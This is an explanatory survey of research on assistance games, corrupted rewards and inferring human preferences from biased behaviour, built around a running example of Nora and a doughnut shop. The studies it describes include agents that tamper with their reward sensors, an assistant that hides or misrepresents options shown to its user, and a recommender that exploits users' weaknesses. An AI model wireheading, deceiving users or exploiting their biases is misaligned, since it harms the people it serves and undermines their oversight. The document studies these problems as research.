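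An AI can always defer without loss to a user who knows everything it knows. But Garber and colleagues show that when the user lacks some of that knowledge, giving the user more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often. Letting the two exchange a few messages can have the same effect. The results concern a single decision, but they mean designers can't assume that keeping the user better informed will make an AI easier to switch off.

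### Can it still be fooled?

An assistance-game agent seems protected from wireheading because it uses what it observes only as evidence about θ, and forging the evidence wouldn't change θ. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended this view in the comments on Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). He argued that an AI won't take someone's words at face value if it knows it caused them, and has no reason to try to influence what people say if it doesn't know that it can. Christiano wrote that he could not construct an agent of this kind that would manipulate people to learn an easier goal.

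Armstrong replied that the result depends on how the AI models people. Suppose it models humans as always rational and can predict that a woman forcibly given heroin will ask for more. It can't attribute her request to addiction, so it can only conclude that she values heroin when someone forces it on her, and it gives her the drug.

Jessica Taylor, another researcher, responded with a less rigid model. The AI thinks there is a 40% chance that the woman likes heroin, which would be worth 5 to her, and a 60% chance that she dislikes it, which would be worth −5. It also expects her to report her preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not she has taken the drug. Giving her heroin has an expected value of −1 and provides no extra information, so the AI doesn't do it. But it holds back partly because it wrongly expects that she would probably still say no afterwards. Armstrong's AI correctly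 predicts her addiction but misunderstands what it means.

An agent can also go wrong without trying to manipulate anyone. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an assistance game with two states, pictured here as rooms. The supervisor prefers room 1. From either room, the robot can go to room 1, go to room 2, or let the supervisor decide. Her decision has no effect in room 1. In room 2 she can press "leave" or "stay", but the robot's camera is faulty there and always shows her pressing "stay".

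When the robot lets her decide in room 2, she presses "leave", which works only half the time. The robot sees her press "stay" and then finds itself in room 1 half the time. It considers two explanations:

- She prefers room 1 and pressed "leave", the camera misread her, and the "leave" button works half the time.
- She prefers room 2 and pressed "stay", the camera was right, and the "stay" button works half the time.

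Both explanations predict exactly what the robot sees, however often it repeats the experiment. The robot considers a working camera more likely than a faulty one, so it concludes that the supervisor prefers room 2. It then stays there for good and incurs the maximum regret. The robot is trying to give her what she wants, not pursuing a false reading for its own sake, but all its evidence fits the wrong answer.

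When Everitt first described this example online, a reader objected that the robot can move from room 1 to room 2 but the supervisor can't, so she never gets a chance to show in room 1 that she would rather not go. If they had the same actions, the reader suggested, the robot's false belief might do no harm. Everitt replied that the robot doesn't need that action, because chance could take it to room 2, and that it only needs to be able to force a stay there. The example works because the robot can't learn which room the supervisor prefers from her actions in room 1.

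Another reader thought the misreading was an awkward device and proposed a human who doesn't act on her preferences. In this version, the camera works but room 2 contains a drug or a stream of propaganda. The supervisor would prefer room 1 if she were thinking clearly, but once she is in room 2 she presses "stay". The robot sees this correctly but still draws the same wrong conclusion if its model of her leaves out the drug's effect. Everitt agreed that the mathematics would be much the same. He had chosen a sensory error because it doesn't require an irrational human, and because he was interested in an agent that wireheads itself. The drug is harder to deal with in practice, because a better camera wouldn't help and the supervisor would confirm the robot's mistake if it asked her in room 2.

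### How much corruption an agent can tolerate

Everitt and colleagues treat such errors as cases of corrupted reward. Each state has a true reward, which a corruption function turns into an observed reward. The agent receives only the observed reward. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces maximum observed reward.

They prove that no agent can be sure of doing well if the corruption can take any form. For every policy, there is some combination of true rewards and corruption under which its regret is at least half the worst regret that any policy can suffer. Suppose the robot can spend its time in the shower or baking cakes. One activity is truly worth 1 point an hour and the other 0, but corruption could make the robot's readings the same whichever is the good one. If the robot commits to one activity, it may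 lose a point every hour. If it splits its time equally, it loses half a point an hour in either case, and no other split can guarantee a smaller loss.

The theorem allows for extreme corruption, so Everitt and colleagues also consider easier worlds, where only a few states are corrupt, many states have high true reward, and the agent can reach any state. Even for these worlds, they construct cases in which the agent loses almost all the available reward. This happens both to an agent that maximises observed reward and to one that uses it only as evidence of true reward, as an assistance-game agent would. The second agent cannot find out which states are corrupt, so it settles on whichever observed reward seems the best sign of high true reward, and that may come from a corrupt state.

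An agent can avoid being misled by a broken sensor if it can learn about a state from somewhere else. In standard reinforcement learning, the robot finds out the reward for showering only while it is in the shower, where its sensor is broken. If it can ask a person in the kitchen about showering, the broken sensor no longer matters. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent using reward as evidence will eventually do well if it can learn about every state from at least one place known to be safe, or if at most *q* places are corrupt and it can learn about every state from more than 2*q* places. For example, if at most one place is corrupt, reports from three places are enough, because at least two are correct.

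Watching a person's actions often doesn't meet these conditions, because they mainly show her preferences between outcomes she can reach from where she is. In the two-room example, all the evidence about room 2 comes from room 2. Everitt and colleagues expect more from stories, which can describe any situation from anywhere, and from a supervisor's careful evaluations in a safe laboratory. They recommend combining sources, much as children learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents.

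Several sources help only if they don't share the same error. An agent can't distinguish a world in which nothing is corrupt from one in which everything is corrupt in the same way. The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, which makes sense for a broken camera. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that modeling an irrational human probably requires different assumptions. If the assistant has changed Nora's mind about praise, her edits, her ratings and the stories she tells about her career may all be wrong in the same way.

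When an agent cannot cross-check rewards, it can choose at random among many states with high observed reward instead of going to the highest. In a small grid with one corrupt tile, a standard learner averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of about 0.01. Agents that chose at random among the tiles with high observed reward averaged a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77. This works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

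### Forbidding actions that bias the evidence

An earlier proposal leaves the evidence as it is and restricts what the agent may do. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that uses its reward signal to learn a utility function, an unknown rule that gives each state a value. The agent has one set of beliefs, B, about the reward it will observe, and another, C, about which utility function is correct. It can use either to predict the reward it will get in a state. The predictions normally match, but if the agent has set its sensor to always read 1, then under B a reward of 1 is certain, while under C it may be unlikely.

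In one example, a chess-playing agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1. It can also reach a neutral position, which is worth 0 either way. An unconstrained agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to 1. This reading rules out the possibility that losing is worth −1, so the agent becomes certain that losing is worth 1 and scores itself 1. A riggable learning process has the same fault.

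Everitt and Hutter allow the agent only those actions for which B and C agree about every possible reward in every state that might follow:

B(*r* | *s*) = C(*r* | *s*)

Setting the sensor to 1 breaks this rule, because B then assigns a probability of 100% to a reward of 1, while C assigns it one third. Without that option, losing is worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the agent prefers the neutral position. The agent can still learn from the reward it observes but, as in an unriggable process, it can't choose an action that it expects to shift its beliefs in a particular direction.

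The rule doesn't need a list of forbidden kinds of tampering. In principle it covers drugging a referee as well as breaking a sensor, if the agent predicts the effect on its reward. But it doesn't ban all tampering. If the agent thought losing was equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, swapping the two readings would leave both probabilities at one half. The rule would therefore permit the swap, even though the agent would then learn the opposite of the truth. The agent would have no incentive to make the swap, however, because the rule makes it value each state by its current beliefs.

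In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum, while the constrained agent almost always chose one where the sensor worked. Both the test and the proof cover only a single action followed by a single reward. The method also requires B and C to agree whenever the sensor is working. The most practical way Everitt and Hutter found to ensure this starts with a few states where the designer knows the sensor works. If the feedback came from people instead, the designer would need to be similarly confident that their judgement was sound in some situations.

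### Hiding things from a user for her own good

Even an assistant with the right goal may have reason to control what its user sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which neither the assistant nor the user sees everything. It defines observation interference as giving the user less information than the assistant could have given her without changing anything else.

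An assistant may interfere with what the user sees because it knows something she doesn't. In one example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of some software. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other programs but can't tell her, so it removes the incompatible ones from the list. Every optimal pair of user and assistant policies in this example involves hiding something. If the user knows how the assistant filters the list, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one, because it contains only compatible versions.

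The assistant may also interfere to find out what the user wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers with similar processors, and the assistant will later have to choose for her between a machine built around an ordinary processor and one built around a graphics chip. Her present choice won't reveal which kind she prefers. The assistant can find out by making one of the two computers look like a graphics machine and seeing which she picks. This misleads her about the first decision so that the assistant can serve her better in the second. Emmons and colleagues prove that these two reasons for interfering disappear if the user and the assistant can tell each other everything relevant, but they expect that in practice communication will take effort and sometimes fail.

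The remaining reason to withhold information is that the user makes mistakes, and communication doesn't remove it. Suppose a command has two settings. One is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual tells the user which setting is better and by how much, while a summary tells her only which is better. A Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 who reads the summary compares an expected 4 with 0 and picks correctly 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. If she reads the manual, she is almost always right when the difference is 7 but right only 73% of the time when it is 1, for an average of 3.86. The assistant therefore does better to give her only the summary.

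Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide some of them. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant's best policy was to hide all but one, which amounted to choosing for her. When she chose more reliably, hiding products did more harm because it kept her from using what she knew about them. The simulation models the user with the Boltzmann formula instead of studying real people. The user in the manual example makes more mistakes only because this formula makes errors more likely when the options are closer in value. An assistant that relied on the formula could withhold information from people who would have used it well.

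Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the original work on assistance games, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that these games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He did not think that building current systems as solutions to such games would by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe, because present methods can't track the kinds of uncertainty a very capable system would need to track. He added that real cases involve many people, partial information and rewards that change over time, whereas the basic game has one person whose θ never changes.

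## Inferring preferences from a person who gives in to temptation

The robot in an assistance game usually assumes that a person makes random mistakes or none at all, but many human mistakes go in the same direction every time.

### Choices that fit no reward function

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. Most took the certain $3,000. When 95 people chose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, most preferred the chance of $4,000. As Athenarium's *Prospect Theory* explains, the second pair of options is the first pair with only a 25% chance that the gamble goes ahead.

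Suppose u gives the value of each sum of money, with u(0) = 0. Taking the certain money implies that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Taking the 20% chance implies that 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), and multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000). No values satisfy both conditions. Adding random error doesn't explain the choices either. In the Boltzmann formula, dividing both chances by four also divides the difference in value by four, which should move choices closer to an even split without changing which option is more popular.

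The economist Maurice Allais had challenged expected utility with a similar example in 1953. According to Tversky and Kahneman (1992), experiments have confirmed such findings with real and hypothetical payoffs. Tversky and Kahneman also describe how wording alone can change a choice. In their best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people. When the question described two programmes by lives saved, 72% of people preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When another 155 people read about the same programmes described by deaths, only 22% chose the one in which 400 people would certainly die.

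An irrelevant number can affect how much people think something is worth. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed business students products such as computer equipment, wine and chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, so that 34 became $34, and said whether they would pay it. They then named the most they would pay, under rules that rewarded an honest answer. Although the researchers reminded everyone that the digits were random, students with numbers in the lowest fifth would pay $8.64 on average for a bottle of Côtes du Rhône, and those in the highest fifth $27.91. The researchers report these averages in a later article, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*. This is also an effect of question order, since the students considered an arbitrary price before naming their own.

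Discover's *Predictably Irrational, behavioral economics in 13 chapters* lists average bids for a cordless keyboard that rose from $16.09 in the lowest group to $55.64 in the highest, yet every group still bid more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues warn that this pattern creates an "illusion of order", as if stable preferences had produced the prices. A system that saw only one student's bids would find them consistent and could not tell from them that different digits would have led to different prices.

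### Six now or ten later

Preferences can also reverse as an event gets closer. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, people typically choose the $110. But 30 days later, some would take the $100 immediately instead of waiting another day for the $110.

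Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, study this problem through a person who passes a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café. They use hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first stretch of delay and more gently after that. In its simplest form,

value = R / (1 + delay)

Suppose Nora plans to eat at the café. A doughnut is worth 6 to her and the café's lunch is worth 10, but the café is one step beyond the shop.

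| Where Nora is | Doughnut | Café lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps before the shop | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/5 = 2 |
| One step before the shop | 6/2 = 3 | 10/3 ≈ 3.3 |
| At the shop door | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 |

Nora prefers the café for the whole walk and changes her mind only at the door. This couldn't happen if she discounted exponentially, which means multiplying a reward by the same factor γ for each step of delay. When she was *d* steps from the shop, the doughnut would be worth 6γ^*d* and the lunch 10γ^(*d*+1). The lunch would always be worth 10γ/6 times as much as the doughnut, so her preference would be the same at every distance.

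Her route depends on whether she foresees the change. Evans and colleagues call a person naive if she expects her future self to share her present priorities. A naive Nora takes the direct road expecting to walk past the shop, but goes in. A sophisticated Nora predicts that she would give in. If a longer road reaches the café in five steps, she takes it, because she values the lunch at 10/6 ≈ 1.7 and the doughnut she would otherwise eat at 1.5.

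### What eight doughnuts in ten visits mean

Suppose a system sees Nora arrive at the shop door ten times and buy a doughnut eight times. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 implies that the doughnut is worth ln(8/2) ≈ 1.39 more to her than the lunch, and any other positive β would also give the doughnut the higher value. An assistant that acted on this estimate might try to help by sending doughnuts to her home.

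A model with hyperbolic discounting can explain the same purchases while still accounting for her plan. At the door, the doughnut is worth 6 − 5 = 1 more than the discounted lunch, and with β ≈ 1.39 the formula predicts she will buy it 80% of the time. But her choices at the door also fit other values. A doughnut worth 1.5 and a lunch worth 1 would give the same difference, because 1.5 − ½ = 1, and then she really would prefer doughnuts.

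The system can tell these apart if it also sees her choose from further away. Suppose Nora sometimes has to order before she leaves home, with the same waits as in the top row of the table, and she orders the café lunch two times out of three. The lunch leads by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and with β ≈ 1.39 the model predicts that split. Only values of 6 for the doughnut and 10 for the lunch fit both sets of choices. Even if β is unknown, the system can conclude that the lunch is worth 1⅔ times as much to her as the doughnut. A Boltzmann model with fixed values and no discounting predicts the same split at home and at the door, so it can't explain both. The calculation assumes that the discounting is a bias, but observation alone can't rule out that Nora wants different things at different distances.

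Evans and colleagues automate this kind of reasoning. Their program models many possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how steeply they discount, whether they foresee their lapses, and how randomly they choose. It then calculates how probable each one is given the observed routes. In one test, someone ate at the doughnut shop on two trips out of three and took a detour to the café on the other. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

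A person may take an odd route out of ignorance rather than temptation. If the detour passes a closed noodle shop, the person may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The program assigns this explanation some probability when it treats the person's knowledge as uncertain.

Evans and colleagues tested whether people reason similarly. They showed 120 participants earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then one of the two routes. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 participants saw a route without the earlier trips and explained it in their own words. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program's three most probable explanations matched theirs. When 50 participants saw all three trips from the test, 54% thought the person preferred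 the café.

The last figure has a margin of error of seven percentage points, so it is compatible with an even split. It still suggests that people don't just count visits, since the doughnut shop had twice as many. But the experiments can only test whether the program agrees with human judges, because the traveller was imaginary and nobody could check what she really wanted.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

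The program works because its designers guessed correctly which biases to include. Shah and colleagues give an example of how a wrong guess can backfire. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, but a system that explains everything by hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. It could then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

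One system tries to learn a person's biases from data. It represents the person as a reward function and a planner. The planner, a neural network, turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour, so behaviour alone can't reveal the reward function and the system needs extra assumptions. One version learns the planner from 7,000 examples in which the person's reward function is given, then uses it to infer the reward function in 1,000 new cases. The other version is given no reward functions. It starts with a planner trained to choose optimally and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. Both versions assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks.

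The researchers tested both versions on six kinds of simulated people moving around small grids. Some planned optimally, some gave in to nearby rewards, some took detours to avoid those rewards, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some underestimated or overestimated their chance of slipping off course. The researchers simulated each kind with and without random mistakes in following its plan. The table shows how much of the available reward the system could earn for these people by acting on the reward function it inferred, averaged over the six kinds.

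| How the system modelled people | Without random mistakes | With random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal choice | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann choice | 75% | 85% |
| Planner learned from known reward functions | 87% | 92% |
| Planner learned from an optimal starting point | 84–87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, with no learned biases | 96% | 48% |

The learned planners did well in both columns, while each fixed assumption failed in one. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy as a planner outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their figures support this for people who made no random mistakes, since the exact calculation did better even when it ignored those people's biases. The learned planners did far better for people who did make random mistakes. When the system had neither known reward functions nor an optimal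 starting point, it earned less than 3% of the available reward on average.

### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

A person's bias can make her preferences easier to infer if the system models the bias correctly. Suppose again that a doughnut is worth 6 to Nora. If she were rational and patient, she would go to the café whether the lunch was worth 7 or 70, so her choice would reveal little about its value. The Nora who gives in to temptation counts the lunch at half its value when she is at the door, so she would buy a doughnut if the lunch was worth 10 but not if it was worth 70. If she usually buys the doughnut, a system that knows how she discounts can conclude that the lunch is worth less than 12.

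Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan investigated this effect in *Human irrationality*. A rational planner values an action by adding its immediate reward to the expected value of what follows. The researchers altered each part of this calculation in turn to simulate overconfidence, optimism, short-sightedness and several other biases. In 20 small random worlds, every kind of bias except a distorted response to gains and losses led, at some strength, to better inference than perfect rationality did. They gave the system the type and strength of the bias in each case.

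They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible sets of priorities. When she planned seven steps ahead, she drove in much the same way whatever her priorities were, so the system learned almost nothing about them. When she planned only three steps ahead, she swerved off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed and merged normally otherwise, so watching her removed about half of the system's uncertainty. Similarly, *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports that when people make yes-or-no decisions with incomplete information, it is easier to learn how they weigh different mistakes against each other if the right answer is harder to know, even if they decide imperfectly.

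The advantage disappears if the system has the wrong model. When Chan and his colleagues had the system treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may go to a small reward because she never considered a larger one further away. A system that treats her as Boltzmann-rational assumes she weighed both, so it infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

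The system often did better than with the Boltzmann model when its model of the person had the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or even the wrong form of short-sightedness. All these people were simulated because, as *Human irrationality* explains, researchers have no independent record of a real person's reward function to check an inference against.

### How accurate the model has to be

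No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that even a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, then for any data and any assumed model there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as you like, but whose reward function the system gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred reward function is more than half the largest error possible.

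To construct this person, the researchers change how likely she is to take the exact actions in the data and leave her behaviour almost unchanged everywhere else. A real person is unlikely to have a peculiar attraction to precisely the steering angles that a system happened to record. Hong and colleagues therefore also look for conditions that rule out such cases, and prove that

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) E[D]

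Here θ̃ describes the inferred reward function and θ\* the true one. D measures how far the person's actual choice probabilities are from the model's, and *c* is a positive constant. Halving the model's error therefore halves the bound on the error in the reward. The main condition is log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause her to switch to vanilla. Many biases satisfy this condition, but it fails in a simple navigation problem.

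They tested the result in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Ten people played it, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then gave the inference system a series of models of the player, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. As the models became more like the human players, the system's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved, with no sudden large errors.

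This is encouraging for someone who already has a good model, but the Boltzmann model of Nora is far from accurate. With the true values of 6 and 10 and β ≈ 1.39, it predicts that she will buy a doughnut on about one visit in 257, but she buys one on eight visits in ten. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify a single reward function if the model of the person were correct, so they don't address the problem of several explanations fitting equally well.

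A system can also be wrong about the options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers someone buying a pack of peanuts. If she never noticed a cheaper pack, a robot that assumes she saw it may conclude that she likes paying more. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes she had, judged by her true reward function, and the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what she wants. Other errors about her options do much less damage, so a designer who can't avoid such errors might at least choose a safer kind.

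Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, try to infer what a person pays attention to. A driver who passes close to a cyclist might not care about the cyclist or might not have seen him, and standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't distinguish the two. The researchers tested their method on real driving scenarios recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, but the drivers whose attention it estimated were AI agents.

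### Using a language model to spot human bias

Language models can also be used to detect biases, since their training data includes a lot of writing about biases. Horter and colleagues lower β for choices that a language model judges to be biased. They tested this method on questions such as the Linda problem, which describes a politically active philosophy graduate and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the more specific answer, although it can't be more probable.

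The researchers built training data in which the biased answer won three comparisons out of four. A model trained on these data with a fixed β answered correctly less than 2% of the time. With the adjusted β, it answered correctly 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the adjusted β beat the fixed β by over 80 percentage points. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one percentage point.

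These results are less relevant to Nora than they might seem, because the researchers generated the biased labels themselves and every question had a correct answer that a quarter of the labels supported. There is no established correct answer to whether Nora should eat the doughnut. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but argue that they do this only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational.

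A language model may also share the bias it is supposed to detect. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) put sixteen questions from psychology to four older models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. The models mostly gave rational answers to questions about beliefs and more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Most of Gemini's responses were human-like on five of the six preference questions, most of Claude's on four, and most of GPT-4's and Llama's on three. If newer models follow the same pattern, a language model would be better at judging errors of belief, such as the Linda problem, than at judging temptation.

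*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that language models imitate human behaviour even when it isn't evidence of a preference, and even when the text explicitly describes it as a bias. In one of the four studies it describes, language models were shown people preferring currencies in ways that didn't match what the money was worth.

### The danger of learning the weakness first

A system that has learned someone's biases can use them against her. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for an AI to learn people's irrationalities than their values. An AI that has learned only Nora's values has to offer her something she wants in order to influence her, whereas one that has learned only how to tempt her can influence her without giving her anything in return.

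They illustrate this with a simulated system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Each video has five features that may match the user's preferences, such as its genre, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user watches to the end is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user is more likely to finish the video when either distance is small, but she benefits only when Δ_R is small. Her reward for watching is 10 − 100Δ_R², compared with 0 for doing something else.

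The researchers averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A system that knew users' preferences and weaknesses, and aimed to have its videos watched in full, succeeded about 77% of the time. Its users averaged a reward of about −2.4, so they would have been better off doing something else. A system that always chose the video the user would prefer had its videos watched in full only about 46% of the time, but its users averaged a reward of about +3.

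Two other systems also optimised for full views but started with less information. The one that started with only users' preferences did the least harm at first, because it could attract users only with videos close to what they liked. As it learned their weaknesses from what they watched, it began to exploit those weaknesses, and its users' reward fell. The one that started with only users' weaknesses exploited them as much as it could at first, and became less harmful as it learned what people liked. Both came to behave more like the system that had full information.

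The simulation shows that learning values first only delays the harm if the system's goal remains the same. It can't show how much exploitation happens in practice, because Gorman and Armstrong assumed that tricks increase viewing without benefiting the viewer. An assistant that knows how steeply Nora discounts could use that knowledge to exploit her weakness, by showing her a doughnut advertisement as she reaches the shop, or to help her avoid it, by offering to order her café lunch before she leaves home.

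Gorman and Armstrong recommend that an AI learn values directly instead of learning biases and then deducing values from behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the doughnut example, where the system could recover Nora's plan only because it had a model of her discounting. Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge that behaviour alone is not enough, and that a designer has to add normative assumptions to settle what counts as a preference or a mistake when observation can't. They expect developers to try some of these assumptions, see what the AI does and refine them, because a complete list would be too complex to write by hand. Before that process is finished, the AI may have learned enough about people to manipulate them while its goals are still wrong.

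## The same behaviour explained by opposite preferences

A program could work out Nora's preference for the café over the doughnut shop only because its designers had told it which biases a person might have. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) conclude in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without such help, even a complete record of someone's behaviour is compatible with any preferences, and that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

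### A person as a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (*p*, R) of a planner and a reward function. If π is the person's policy, then

*p*(R) = π

They make the task as easy as possible by letting the AI know π perfectly. The AI can then predict what Nora would do in any situation, including ones that never arise, so it has nothing more to learn from watching her. It only has to split π into what she wants and how she goes about getting it.

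For any policy π and reward function R, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(R) = π, a difficulty that Shah and colleagues also faced. One such planner produces π whatever reward function it receives. Nora's behaviour is therefore consistent with loving doughnuts, hating them, or caring only about the colour of the shop door. An AI that acts on the wrong reward function can incur at least half of the maximum regret, for the same reason that an agent with corrupt rewards can.

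Reasoning with probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. To judge how well a reward function explains Nora's behaviour, the AI has to calculate

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, *p*) P(*p*)

where the sum runs over planners. P(*p*) is the probability of each way of planning before the AI has seen any behaviour, and someone has to supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to the philosopher David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

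*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains a milder ambiguity about rewards that remains even when the AI knows the planner. Suppose Nora gets a bonus for arriving at the shop door and loses it, adjusted for discounting, when she leaves. If she plans rationally, the bonus doesn't change her behaviour, so an AI watching her can't tell whether it exists. The AI can recover her reward function except for bonuses of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching optimal behaviour in enough different environments can resolve this sort of ambiguity. It can't resolve uncertainty about the planner, and that uncertainty may leave the AI pursuing the opposite of what Nora wants.

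### Explanations that fit everything

Suppose Nora only chooses between a doughnut and the café lunch. She always picks the lunch when ordering from home and always buys the doughnut when at the shop door. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy, including hers.

| Explanation | Reward for what she does | Reward for the alternative | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
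| She is indifferent to everything | 0 | 0 | Follows her policy regardless of reward |
| She is perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| She is perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

If Nora is perfectly rational, she wants lunch when she is at home and a doughnut when she is at the door. If she is perfectly anti-rational, she wants a doughnut at home and lunch at the door, and she makes the wrong choice every time. An AI trying to help her would leave all her choices alone in the first case and reverse all of them in the second. If she is indifferent, nothing the AI does can help or harm her.

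These explanations look contrived, because each of them just copies her policy into the planner or the reward function. It is harder to dismiss an explanation that keeps everything sensible about her psychology and reverses the signs. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −*p*, as one that flips the sign of every reward before planning as *p* would. It follows that

−*p*(−R) = *p*(R) = π

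In the sensible explanation, a doughnut is worth 6 to Nora, the lunch is worth 10, and she discounts hyperbolically. In the reversed one, they are worth −6 and −10. At the door, the reversed planner flips these values back to 6 and 10, discounts the lunch to 5 as before, and picks the doughnut. Nora now appears to dislike the lunch even more than the doughnut and to plan consistently against her own interests. Both explanations make the same predictions about her, but an AI that acted on the reversed one would try hardest to keep her away from the café.

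### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a theory's description. A pair that fits π has to reproduce what Nora would do in every possible situation, so the short sentence "Nora likes the lunch more but gives in to whatever is close" isn't a complete explanation.

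In the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy π. A few more instructions turn π into a planner that always outputs π, and adding a reward function of zero completes the indifferent pair. The rational pair has a reward function that gives 1 for following π and a planner that searches for the action with the highest reward. Flipping the sign of the reward and searching for the lowest reward instead gives the anti-rational pair. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and each conversion adds at most 200, none of the degenerate pairs takes more than 1,000,200 bits. The sensible pair and its reverse also differ by at most 200 bits, because flipping the signs turns either into the other.

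This argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair requires a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c*-reasonable if the conversions never add more than *c* to the length of a program, and they prove their results for languages with a small *c*. They leave it to intuition how small *c* must be, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But the requirement is modest, because in most ordinary languages a short loop is enough to search for the highest reward.

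Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose reward function is as simple as possible, while limiting only the planner's complexity favours the other two degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would probably still allow mixtures, such as a Nora who is indifferent at home and perfectly rational at the door. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count a program's running time, and show that efficient versions of the degenerate pairs still do well.

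### The unproved step

These results show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is far from the simplest. They can't prove this without an exact definition of "sensible", which would probably solve the original problem.

They give several reasons to believe it. A sensible pair implies how far a person falls short of her own goals in every situation. It would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The degenerate pairs contain almost no information of this kind, because under them the person loses either nothing or one point at every step.

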